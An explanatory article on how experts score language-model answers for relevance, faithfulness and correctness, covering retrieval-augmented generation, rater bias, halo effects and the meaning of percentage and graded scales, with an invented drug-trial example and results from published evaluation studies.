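# Expert rating of language-model answers: percentage scales, single raters and faithfulness to a source text

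## How experts rate a language model's answers

In expert rating, a person who knows the subject or the source material reads a language model's answers and scores each one. The scale may run from 1 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%, and researchers average the scores to compare systems. They use this method mostly when a good answer takes several sentences and no answer key could list every acceptable wording.

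A language model is a program that receives a text, calculates what is most likely to come next, and writes it. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls this stage pre-training. Further training on examples and feedback then shapes the model for particular uses. A fluent answer can still be false. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models still sometimes generate false information ("hallucinations") and can produce inconsistent outputs from the same input. So someone has to check an answer's content, and any one answer is only one of many the model could have given.

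### Retrieval-augmented generation

When a model writes from what it absorbed in training, the reader has no document to check the answer against. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies one. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the design under that name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A first component, the retriever, turns the question and every chunk into lists of numbers and picks the chunks whose numbers best match those of the question. A second component, the generator, is a language model that reads the question together with a retrieved chunk and writes the answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over the retrieved passages z:

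p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator writes y given that passage. Many later systems simply put the best few passages into the model's input along with the question.

The retrieved passages are then the source text on which the answer is supposed to rest, but the generator can also draw on what it learned in training. On a standard set of questions, when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still gave it 11.8% of the time. This helps a user who only wants the right answer, but it means that a right answer can have no support in the source.

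### An invented example

Consider a drug trial, invented for illustration. The source text has three sentences: "The trial enrolled 120 adults. Pain fell in 54 of the 80 who took the drug and in 14 of the 40 who took placebo. Children were not tested." A user asks whether the drug relieves pain. The model's answer makes five claims, a claim being a single checkable statement:

1. The trial enrolled 120 adults.
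2. About two-thirds of those on the drug had less pain.
3. That is nearly twice the placebo rate.
4. The drug is safe for children.
5. It is taken by mouth.

An expert rater could score this answer on at least three criteria.

- Relevance is how well the answer addresses the question asked.
- Faithfulness is how far the source text supports what the answer says, whether or not the source is right.
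- Correctness is whether what the answer says is true.

A claim can be correct without having support in the source, as claim 5 is if the drug happens to be a tablet. A whole-answer score is one number that a rater gives the entire answer on one criterion. On the faithfulness scale in *HumaniBench* (2025), for instance, 100 means that the answer adds no facts and alters none.

### Why exact matching fails

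The cheapest test uses a program instead of a rater. The program compares the model's answer with a list of accepted answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and marks it correct only if it exactly matches one of them. If the accepted answer for the invented trial were "54 of 80 patients", the program would mark "about two-thirds" wrong.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared exact matching against a list of official answers with human judgment in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They took 301 questions from a popular benchmark and collected 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs from 12 systems. Two judges, who could use a search engine, marked every pair without knowing which system had produced the answer or whether it came from the official list. A third judge settled their 202 disagreements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI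 model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. A version of InstructGPT that had seen some sample questions and answers ranked second from last by exact match, but the judges' marks put it ahead of the system that had ranked first. More than half of the correct answers that exact matching missed meant the same as a listed one, such as "a virtual reality world" for "a virtual reality simulator".

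Longer lists of accepted answers help, but someone has to think of every entry. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, had gaps in its list that its developers discovered only because many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct answers. String matching works if that set has one member, but in ordinary language it has a great many, because people can paraphrase.

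Chandak and colleagues also propose having a second language model grade short answers by comparing them with a reference answer. Recent models agreed with human graders about as consistently as two human graders agreed with each other. This removes much of the need for human graders when a question is specific enough to have a single answer in substance. It helps less with a question like the one about the drug, where researchers still ask experts to read the answers because two good ones may include different facts and a mostly good one may contain a single dangerous sentence.

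### The steps of a rating study

A small study by Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in materials science*, is about how laboratories make graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

An experienced graphene researcher first wrote 20 questions, eight on the main fabrication methods and only four on mechanisms. The mix of question types affects the scores. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PlantGPT*, tested models on 110 questions about plant genes, the high-scoring questions tended to ask what something is or does, and the low-scoring ones asked how or why. The same models would have scored higher on a test with more "what" questions.

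Cho and colleagues also prepared reference answers. One expert drafted them from professional knowledge, without looking at the papers that the RAG systems would search. Two other experts reviewed the drafts, and all three revised them until they agreed.

The team put all 20 questions to two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, each with and without retrieval. This produced 80 answers to be rated. The retrieval versions received the five best-matching texts from a collection of 300 papers on graphene.

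Raters then need a rubric, the written rules that determine what earns or loses points. Cho and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 10 that reflected how well an answer agreed in content and fact with the reference answer. Their experts were therefore judging something close to correctness. Zhang and colleagues instead divided 100 points among ten criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 20 |
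| Relevance | 15 |
| Completeness, depth, clarity, up-to-dateness, practicality | 10 each |
| References, language, recognition of limitations | 5 each |

An answer can lose all 20 accuracy points on this rubric and still score 80 out of 100, so readers can learn little from the total without seeing how the points are divided.

Before scoring began, Cho and colleagues hid which system had written each answer and shuffled the order of the answers on the evaluation sheets. Hiding the source keeps a rater's opinion of a product, or of retrieval in general, from affecting the score. Shuffling keeps any one system from being marked down because its answers always come last, when the rater may have grown tired or stricter.

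Nine experts scored the answers independently, with three experts rating each answer. The team averaged the three scores for each answer and then compared the averages for each system. Gemini scored 6.92 with retrieval and 6.37 without, and Qwen scored 6.68 and 5.68. Averaging reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks, but it also hides disagreement. Scores of 6, 6 and 6 have the same mean as 2, 7 and 9, though the second set suggests that one expert saw a serious fault. Gemini's gain of 0.55 points was measured on only 20 questions about one material, a limitation that Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

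### OpenScholar's expert evaluation

A larger and better-known case is the evaluation of OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), a RAG system that answers questions about scientific literature by searching 45 million open-access papers. It retrieves candidate passages, reorders them by relevance with a second model, drafts an answer with citations, then generates feedback on the draft and uses it to revise the answer.

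For the expert evaluation, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 literature-review questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answered them by hand, taking an average of 56 minutes per question. Three systems answered the same questions: OpenScholar running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenScholar running on a small model that the team had trained, and GPT-4o without retrieval. Sixteen experts rated the answers. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody rated responses to their own questions.

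Each rater saw a question, a model's answer and the human answer. The rater scored both answers from 1 to 5 for organization, coverage, relevance and overall usefulness, then chose the better one or declared a tie. For relevance, an answer earned a 5 only if every piece of information contributed, and a 1 if it strayed far from the question. Raters called the two answers "A" and "B" in their written comments, which suggests that the labels were neutral. They may still have recognized the model's answers by length, since OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. To check whether length explained the preferences, Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the human length. Experts still preferred the model's answers or declared a tie in 75% of cases.

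Overall, experts preferred OpenScholar's answer to the human one 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% when it ran on the small model. They preferred GPT-4o alone to the human answer 32% of the time. One to three experts reviewed each item, depending on who was available, so some scores are averages and others are one person's opinion. The experts spent about five minutes on each item. OpenScholar's GPT-4o answers averaged 716 words and the human answers 290, and reading both at an ordinary speed takes most of that time, so few raters can have opened the cited papers.

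The rubric did not ask the experts to rate faithfulness, and a program checked the citations instead. The relevance scores did not reflect how well the citations supported the answers, most clearly for GPT-4o used on its own. It received the highest relevance score of the three systems, 4.50 out of 5, yet when the program checked its answers to the same questions, under 1% of its citations passed as supporting the sentence they were attached to. The human answers reached 44% on this measure. Asai and colleagues consider the measure possibly too strict, because the supporting citation sometimes sits in the next sentence, but strictness can't explain so wide a gap.

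*Nature* has since accepted a journal version, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a February 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built the system with the University of Washington. A press release from Nature Asia (2026) gives the same main result, that the system's answers were more helpful than the experts' around 50% to 70% of the time. The comparison still uses models from 2024, and Ai2 has moved on to newer systems and a revised version of the computer science questions.

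### Who counts as an expert

OpenScholar's expert raters had research experience and publications in the area of the question. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatologists rated four models' advice on pregnancy and family planning for women with rheumatic disease. Some judgments are hard to make without such training. *EvidenT* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from company documents, found that deciding whether a passage was relevant to a query took subject-matter expertise. A language model's relevance ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. This result comes from one specialized domain, and another model or prompt might do better.

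A rater can also be an expert in the source text. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, recruited two raters and encouraged them to read the research paper behind the answers before scoring. Each spent about two and a half hours on the whole exercise, which included scoring only four answers on 12 criteria and completing a survey. The stricter protocol in *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and testing RAG systems, required its two annotators to judge from the displayed text alone, without web searches or outside knowledge.

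The reason for that last rule is that an expert's knowledge can get in the way when rating faithfulness. In claim 5 of the invented trial, a pain specialist who knows the drug as a tablet may read "taken by mouth", recognize it as true and move on. Someone who has only the three sentences of the source will look for the statement and not find it. The specialist is the better rater of correctness, but needs to go back to the source for each claim when rating faithfulness.

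## Relevance, correctness and faithfulness as separate judgments

A rater judges an answer's relevance against the question, its faithfulness against the source text and its correctness against the facts, so one score can change while the other two stay the same. If the question changes, for example, the same answer may become irrelevant, but it remains as faithful and correct as before.

### Answers that meet one criterion and fail another

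In the invented drug trial, a user asked whether the drug relieves pain. Suppose that it does, and that it comes as a tablet. Five possible answers show how the criteria come apart:

| Answer | Relevant | Faithful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Pain fell in a larger share of patients on the drug than on placebo." | yes | yes | yes |
| "The trial enrolled 120 adults." | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes. Pain fell in 54 of the 80 who took it." (The true figure is 45, and the source text has a misprint.) | yes | yes | no |
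| "It is taken by mouth." | no | no | yes |
| "No, it works no better than placebo." | yes | no | no |

The answer with the misprint copies the source exactly, so a rater must give it full marks for faithfulness even after learning the true figure. If the user had asked how to take the drug, "It is taken by mouth" would be relevant but still unfaithful to the source.

If the source text contains no errors, a fully faithful answer is also correct, so a team that trusts its documents completely can read high faithfulness as a sign of correctness. But low faithfulness doesn't mean that an answer is wrong, as the tablet example shows.

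Each failure also needs a different fix. If an answer is faithful but false, someone has to correct the source document. If it is unfaithful, the fault lies with the model or its instructions. If it is irrelevant, the retriever may have picked the wrong passages. A developer can't tell from one overall score which of these to fix.

### Completeness and helpfulness

The bare answer "Yes" to the pain question is relevant, faithful and correct, but it is incomplete because it leaves out how large the effect was. Completeness is the share of the necessary content that an answer includes. Relevance can be defined as the share of the included content that belongs in the answer.

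*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that scores relevance and completeness separately for systems that write long research reports in computer science. Relevance is the fraction of paragraphs that directly address the question, so padding lowers it. Completeness, which the benchmark calls answer recall, is the fraction of points on a list of necessary content that the report covers.

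Many rubrics mix relevance with completeness. The written protocol for human annotators in *ragR* gave an answer half marks for relevance if it omitted an important component. Under that rule, an answer of "Yes" might lose relevance points for what it leaves out, although everything it contains is on topic.

Helpfulness, or how much an answer does for the person who asked, is broader still. It depends on all the other criteria, on the writing, and on what that person cares about. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports by preference and also rate them on each criterion. One expert's rankings mainly followed their own ratings of relevance and completeness. Another gave more weight to relevance and to whether citations supported the claims. Two such experts could give the same ratings on every criterion and still disagree about which report is more helpful. When pairs of experts ranked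 reports on randomly assigned questions, they agreed on the better report, or on a tie, in only 55% of comparisons.

### What an answer should be relevant to

A rater can judge relevance by the words of the question or by what the asker needs to know. Suppose the parent of a nine-year-old asks about a drug. "Children were not tested" may be the most important sentence in the source text for that parent, even though it doesn't address the literal question. A rater who sees only the question might well count it as a digression.

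Raters who have to decide for themselves what counts as relevance can give very different scores. In a study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), *Plausibility as Failure*, three academics rated a chatbot's plan for traveling to a meeting. One gave the lowest score for relevance because the answer "does not provide an actual train schedule". Another gave a middling score, noting that the timetable and travel costs were missing. The third gave the top score without comment. The first two were arguably rating completeness.

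Whether extra detail lowers a relevance score depends on the rubric, so readers need to know which rubric the raters followed to interpret the score. An answer with four paragraphs on the question and one off-topic paragraph scores 80% by ScholarQA-CS2's definition. Under the *ragR* protocol, it loses half its marks if the off-topic paragraph counts as "substantial irrelevant material" and none otherwise. It could not get the top score of 5 under OpenScholar's rubric, which required every piece of information to contribute.

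Without a rule for extra material, raters may reward it. Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators tended to see additional details, even irrelevant ones, as a bonus and rarely reported misplaced information. One question asked for a mid-May travel plan to see Japan's cherry blossoms. The chatbot suggested festivals that would already be over and mentioned only at the end that the trees would have finished flowering in most areas. Another question asked for a single public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, and an evaluator complained that the answer listed only one.

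Refusals are also hard to rate. If the source text does not contain the answer, "I don't know" is the most faithful reply, but it does not help the user. The automatic scoring in *ragR* gives such a reply zero for relevance, and the reply contains no claims to check for faithfulness. For this reason, the developers used only questions answerable from the documents when they compared the software with human annotators. A study that includes unanswerable questions needs a separate rule for refusals, or it will penalize a system for reporting that it found nothing.

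### Near-experts and deep experts

Judging relevance in technical material often takes expertise, even though relevance seems to require the least of any criterion. For example, a layperson may see a paragraph on why pain often improves on placebo as a digression, while a pain specialist may consider it essential for interpreting a trial in which 14 of 40 people on placebo improved.

Hwang and colleagues tested how the depth of a rater's expertise affects such judgments. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, and compared them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a "model judge" to score answers in place of a person.

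In the near-expert setting, four computer scientists each rated reports on five existing questions in or near their field. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and rated the reports that answered them. For each question, the experts rated reports from three systems. They ticked a box beside every passage they considered irrelevant, and the model judge flagged irrelevant paragraphs in the same reports.

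The team then compared the reports in pairs and checked whether the expert and the model agreed on which was more relevant, or on a tie. They agreed in 43.3% of the 60 pairs in the near-expert setting and 54.7% of the 75 pairs in the deep-expert setting. Hwang and colleagues read this as the strongest effect of expertise in their data, but with so few pairs, a gap of 11 points could easily be chance. The rank correlation between expert and model, which runs from -1 to 1, was slightly lower among the deep experts, at 0.23 against 0.26.

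A follow-up is more informative about why the experts and the model disagreed. The team took the ten questions from each setting on which the expert's and the model's overall scores differed most, and highlighted all 151 passages where the two had disagreed about relevance. The experts reread each passage and the model's reasons, if it had given any. They could keep their own judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective, meaning that the model's judgment was also defensible.

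In both settings the experts kept their own judgment only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, near-experts switched to the model's answer more often than deep experts did, while deep experts generally called the disagreement subjective. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a difference between the two groups arising by chance was 0.004. The test treated the 151 passages as independent, but they came from a handful of raters and many shared a report, so the true uncertainty is larger.

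Near-experts may have switched because they learned something from the model's reasons, or because they felt less sure of themselves and deferred. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since Hwang and colleagues did not test whether near-experts would have switched as readily for a bad reason. Ignorance is a harder explanation to defend for the deep experts' answers. They had written the questions and knew what they wanted to learn, yet they still thought that many of the disputed passages could reasonably be judged either way. The figures cover only the most contentious questions, so they don't apply to relevance judgments in general, but they do suggest that a single expert marking a passage as relevant is weaker evidence than it seems.

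Averaged across all criteria, the expert's and the model's scores picked the same outcome in 66.7% of pairs in the near-expert setting but only 58.7% in the deep-expert setting. Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing raters to suit the purpose. Deep experts are better for judging whether a report would satisfy a specialist, and near-experts may be a better guide to how a general researcher would receive it.

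### How raters confuse the criteria

Raters may not apply the definitions they are given. Oliveira and colleagues examined this with a team of six researchers in communication technology. One managed the study and removed the names of the chatbots, three evaluated the answers, and two analyzed the evaluators' scores and comments. To avoid hindsight bias, the analysts rated the answers themselves before reading the evaluators' responses.

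Four chatbots answered questions in three rounds:

- In the first round, the evaluators scored answers to ten questions about real events. The form named each criterion, and the scale ran from 1 (never) to 5 (always).
- In the second, they scored answers to seven everyday problems, such as passengers' rights when a bus is late. The form showed only a question for each criterion, without its name.
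- In the third, they answered yes or no to questions about errors. The six prompts were designed to mislead, for example by asking about an event that had never happened.

The analysts compared each score with the explanation beside it and noted when an evaluator had explained the score in terms of a different criterion. In the first round, they found evaluators explaining correctness scores in terms of depth, bias or consistency, and relevance scores in terms of those three criteria and two others. Evaluators explained scores for groundedness, the study's nearest equivalent of faithfulness, in terms of depth. The confusion persisted in the second round, when evaluators judged correctness by whether the information was up to date.

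The analysts' list contains no case of an evaluator directly substituting correctness, relevance or groundedness for one of the others. The three have depth in common, meaning the amount of detail in an answer. If an evaluator gives a detailed answer higher marks on all three, the scores will rise together even if the evaluator never confuses their definitions.

The comments suggest that this happened. Evaluators treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, often without checking whether the references were sound. Answers to the question about bus passengers ranged from 386 to 1,551 words, and the longest was not correspondingly better. In the third round, a chatbot correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes to it as if it did. None of the three evaluators reported this contradiction.

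Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on these surface cues as the tasks became denser and took more work to check. The questions, the form and the date all changed between rounds, so the design can't establish that cause. The study also doesn't report how often each confusion occurred, and its findings depend on two analysts' reading of three people's comments. It is good evidence that educated raters can confuse the criteria even with definitions in front of them, but weak evidence about how common this is.

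### The halo effect

Psychologists have studied this kind of spillover for a century as the halo effect, Edward Thorndike's term for the tendency of one good or bad impression to shift a rater's other scores in the same direction. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), it typically arises when one rater gives several scores to the same performance. Most expert ratings of model answers work this way. The *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies the idea to language models, whose fluent writing can lead a rater to judge the content as truthful.

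The clearest way to detect a halo is to plant a fault that should affect only one score. Jansen and colleagues (2021) varied the number of spelling errors in four essays by learners of English. When the spelling was bad, the 51 trainee teachers grading the essays gave lower marks for almost every other quality too. The answers in the table above could also be used to test for a halo. For example, the only fault of "The trial enrolled 120 adults" is irrelevance, so a rater who gives it a lower score for faithfulness is showing a halo.

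Most studies have no planted faults, so researchers look at correlations instead. If relevance and faithfulness scores rise and fall together across answers, a halo effect may be the reason. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports an evaluation in which more than 100 people took part. One task was to score translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original meaning survives). The two scores correlated so highly that the organizers wondered whether the distinction was real.

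But ratings on different criteria can also correlate because the qualities they measure are related. Denkowski (2010) points out that annotators struggle to get any meaning out of a very disfluent translation, so low fluency reduces how much meaning gets across. Similarly, when the retriever in a RAG system finds nothing useful, the model may drift off topic and fall back on what it learned in training, which lowers both relevance and faithfulness. A method that removed this kind of correlation would make the scores worse.

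Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two in the scoring of student essays. A statistical model first predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. The leftover part is

residual = score given − score predicted

Residuals are the differences between a rater's actual scores and those a statistical model predicts. If a rater who scores an essay higher than predicted on one criterion tends to do the same on the others, the residuals correlate, which suggests a halo. For trained human raters on two sets of essays, the ordinary correlations between criteria were 0.54 to 0.74. Their residual correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included language models as raters. The human raters' scores were the same in both calculations, so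 the estimated size of a halo depends heavily on how one calculates it. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that researchers disagreed about how to define and compute measures of rating quality.

Scores on different criteria are not always closely correlated. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compiled human scores from several text-generation tasks and found mostly low to moderate correlations between criteria, below 0.5. The highest, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was, which are nearly the same thing.

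The two annotators in *ragR* rated nearly all of the 90 answers fully relevant. Relevance scores that vary so little can't be meaningfully correlated with faithfulness scores, so they can't show whether the annotators judged the two separately.

### Separate passes and narrower questions

The usual remedy is to collect each score in a separate pass. In the *RankME* (2018) experiments, crowd workers rated sentences that three systems had generated from structured data. They scored naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together in one version and as separate tasks in the other, where workers rating naturalness did not see the data that the sentence was supposed to express. With separate tasks, the correlation between naturalness and quality on a six-point scale fell from 0.54 to -0.01.

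Careless rating probably doesn't explain this drop in correlation, although it could cause one, since random scores are uncorrelated. When workers used *RankME*'s own method, which has them rate sentences relative to one another, they agreed more closely about naturalness with separate tasks, with a reliability coefficient of 0.42 instead of 0.11. The correlation between naturalness and quality still fell from 0.28 to -0.04.

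Separating the tasks did not reduce every correlation. The correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54 on the six-point scale. The *RankME* paper suggests that this was because workers saw the underlying data in both tasks. Overall quality also included informativeness by definition, so the two should correlate to some degree. For naturalness, the experiment both separated the tasks and hid the data, and hiding the data may account for much of the effect.

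For a RAG system, this suggests having raters score relevance from the question and answer alone, and faithfulness in a separate pass with the source text open. Someone has probably run this test on expert raters, but the closest recent evidence concerns models.

When Sunkavalli had six language models rescore essays with a separate request for each criterion, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

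Narrower questions also improve agreement between human raters and a model judge. Hwang and colleagues compared the model judge's completeness scores with near-experts' overall preferences, and the two matched in 25.0% of pairs. When the same near-experts rated completeness itself, the match rose to 58.3%. Support for claims was harder to compare at first, because the experts and the model had each chosen which claims to check. In a follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the model had also judged, and they agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim.

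Asking raters about specific errors first can also affect their overall ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators checked answers for specific errors and also rated their overall quality, while another group rated only overall quality. The errors correlated more strongly with the first group's overall ratings than with the second's. A study that collects both kinds of score should therefore get the overall ratings from people who have not first checked the answers for errors.

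Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports by preference, and 90 minutes when they also rated each criterion. Warning graders about bias takes much less time. In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues told graders beforehand that spelling errors could distort their other marks, and the graders' judgments became less biased.

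## What a percentage score means and how raters use the scale

Raters often give their scores as percentages, but "70% faithful" can mean three things. It can be the share of the answer's claims that the source text supports, the answer's degree of faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, or the rater's confidence that the answer is faithful.

### Share, degree and confidence

The answer about the invented drug trial gets a different number under each reading. The source text supports three of the answer's five claims, a share of 60%. It gives the enrollment of 120, and its counts work out to 67.5% of patients improving on the drug and 35% on placebo, which supports "about two-thirds" and "nearly twice". It does not support the claims that the drug is safe for children and is taken by mouth.

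A rater who scores the degree of faithfulness might give the same answer 30%, because a parent who believed the claim about children could do real harm. Another might give it 75% for getting the main result right. A rater who instead scores their confidence that the answer is fully faithful will be almost certain that it isn't after comparing it with the three sentences of the source, and will give it about 1%.

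Only the share is a true proportion, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Two raters who agree on what the claims are and which ones have support must both arrive at 60%. Its weakness is that every claim counts the same. The harmless remark about taking the drug by mouth lowers the score by 20 points, as much as the dangerous one about children.

When a score is a degree of faithfulness, the percent sign adds no information because nothing is being counted, and "30%" could as well be 3 out of 10. A rater's confidence that an answer is faithful is a probability, so it can be tested, though not on a single answer. If a rater reports 70% for each of a hundred answers, a thorough check should find about 70 of them faithful. Confidence also depends on how carefully the rater read. A careful reading pushes it toward 0 or 100, whatever the answer's quality, while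 a rater who has only skimmed will stay near the middle.

Instructions to raters can mix these readings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, let their raters use fractional scores "to express uncertainty or fine-grained distinctions". A 3.5 on their 0 to 5 scale could mean that the answer lies between 3 and 4, or that the rater couldn't decide. If three raters read the scale in three ways and give the drug answer 60, 30 and 1, their average of about 30 doesn't measure any one thing.

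### What fixes the middle of the scale

Most percentage scales define their endpoints, and the difficulty is in between. *HumaniBench*, which tests models that answer questions about images, has an unusually detailed instruction for scoring faithfulness. A language model calibrated on human annotations gives the scores, but the same wording could go to a person. It fixes the meaning of 50 twice. One definition is a set of five bands:

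| Score | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| 90–100 | No new facts and no contradictions |
| 70–89 | Perhaps a minor detail slightly beyond the source, but no outright errors or contradictions |
| 50–69 | Some content that the source does not directly support |
| 30–49 | Multiple facts that are not in the source, or key information misstated |
| 0–29 | Mostly invented or contradictory content |

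The other definition is a formula:

faithfulness = (supported claims ÷ all claims) × 100

The formula and the bands can give different scores. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the source supports nine of them and contradicts one. The formula gives 90, but the bands limit an answer with any contradiction to 69. The drug answer scores 60 by the formula, but it contains two facts that are not in the source, which could put it in the 30–49 band.

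The sample output in the instruction has a score of 62.3. For that figure to be a share of claims, an answer would need at least 53 claims, but *HumaniBench* limits the models' answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. A score like 62.3 is therefore a degree, even if the formula implies a share.

The bottom of the scale is ambiguous too. In *HumaniBench*, 0 means that an answer largely contradicts the source or ignores it. For example, the trial's source text does not support "It is taken by mouth" and contradicts "No, it works no better than placebo." The share of the answer supported by the source is 0 in both cases, but a rater who takes 0 to mean contradiction will want to score the first answer higher.

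Survey research suggests that the numbers on a rating scale can change how people interpret it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which the same verbal endpoints were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to +5 for others. People chose the lower half of the scale less often when its numbers were negative. They took a negative number to mean that the opposite quality was present, and a zero to mean that the quality was absent. A faithfulness rubric could use this by giving contradicted claims a negative score and unsupported claims a zero.

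### When averaging is legitimate

Researchers nearly always average the scores, and whether they may do so depends on the reading.

A study can average the share of supported claims across answers or pool the claims from all answers. If the source supports one of two claims in a short answer and nine of ten in a long one, the average across answers is 70%, while the pooled share is 10 of 12, or 83%. Either figure is sound if the study makes clear which one it reports. Averaging confidences is also sound if the rater is well calibrated, because the mean then predicts what fraction of the answers are faithful.

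Averaging degrees also assumes that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in faithfulness. Suppose that system A's two answers score 50 and 50, and system B's score 20 and 90. B has the higher average, 55 to 50. But if answers rated 50 really deserve 60, and the 20 and 90 are right, then A has the higher average, 60 to 55, even though the order of the four answers hasn't changed. We can't tell from the scores alone which spacing is correct. For this reason, Jo and colleagues treat 1 to 5 scales as ordinal, meaning that the numbers give an order but not distances.

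A comparison of averages is reliable if the same system would have the higher average under any such respacing. This holds when, at every possible cut-off, that system has at least as large a share of its answers above the cut-off as the other system does. If each system has the larger share at some cut-offs, the spacing determines which one has the higher average.

This happens in practice. Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *RECITE*, tested how well language models revise the rules on who may join a clinical trial. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, scored each revision from 0, for no overlap with the target revision, to 4, for full equivalence. Over 3,116 cases, its own revisions averaged 2.98 and those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B averaged 2.76. But Llama earned the top score more often:

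| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| Scored 3 or 4 | 75.3% | 61.6% |
| Scored 4 | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| Acceptable, yes or no | 20% | 38% |

If the step from "largely equivalent" to "fully equivalent" counted three times as much as each of the other steps, Llama would have the higher average. That weighting is plausible, because an entry rule that is nearly right can still admit the wrong patients.

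### Graded and yes-or-no judgments

The last row of the table comes from a separate question, in which the judge decided only whether a revision was acceptable. A yes-or-no judgment has only one step, so the problem of spacing disappears, and the difficulty lies entirely in where the judge sets the cut-off. Here the judge seems to have reserved "acceptable" for revisions that were close to fully equivalent. The judge found 20% of GPT-4o's revisions acceptable but scored 75% of the same set 3 or more, so a reader who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the second.

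Ro and Abbasi-Asl chose the 0 to 4 score as their main measure because it agreed with human ratings better than a yes-or-no score did. Ten experts rated 160 cases, which gave 200 pairs of human and model ratings. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.694 for the 0 to 4 score and 0.292 for the yes-or-no score.

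The two figures are different kinds of kappa, so some of the large gap between them may come from how they are calculated. On the 0 to 4 scale, a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts only one-sixteenth as much as one between 0 and 4, whereas a disagreement between yes and no always counts in full. A fairer test would split the graded scores into two groups, say at 3, and calculate the same kappa for both scales. The yes-or-no figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.286, nearly as large as the figure itself.

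Still, a good reason to collect graded scores is that a researcher can convert them to yes-or-no judgments afterward but can't do the reverse.

### Five points or a slider

If some gradation helps, a scale with 101 values might seem better than one with five, because a rater can place an answer between "good" and "very good". Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) tested this with crowd workers in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The workers rated the fluency of translated sentences by how far they agreed with a statement. Some chose from five buttons, and others moved a slider along a 100-point line marked at the quarters.

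Each batch of 100 sentences contained hidden checks. Ten sentences appeared twice, at least 40 judgments apart, so that a worker was unlikely to remember the earlier score. Ten others also appeared in a damaged version, in which the researchers copied two of the words into random places. A careful worker should give a repeated sentence about the same score both times and give a damaged version a lower score than the original. For each worker, the researchers used a statistical test to check whether the drop in score for damaged sentences was reliably larger than the difference between the two scores for repeated ones.

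Before any filtering, the slider did slightly worse. To compare the formats, the researchers cut the slider scores into five categories:

| Kappa | Five buttons | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Same worker, all workers | 0.505 | 0.496 |
| Same worker, those who passed the test | 0.517 | 0.647 |
| Different workers, all workers | 0.160 | 0.119 |
| Different workers, those who passed the test | 0.084 | 0.128 |

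Filtering made the slider ratings much more consistent, but only 13.1% of the slider workers passed. The filter selected people who agreed with themselves, and they agreed with one another hardly more than before. Graham and colleagues conclude that this kind of test does not suit five-point data, where it lowered agreement between workers. So the slider's main advantage in this experiment was that it made careless workers easier to find. Filtering would probably help less with experts, who are less likely to click at random for pay.

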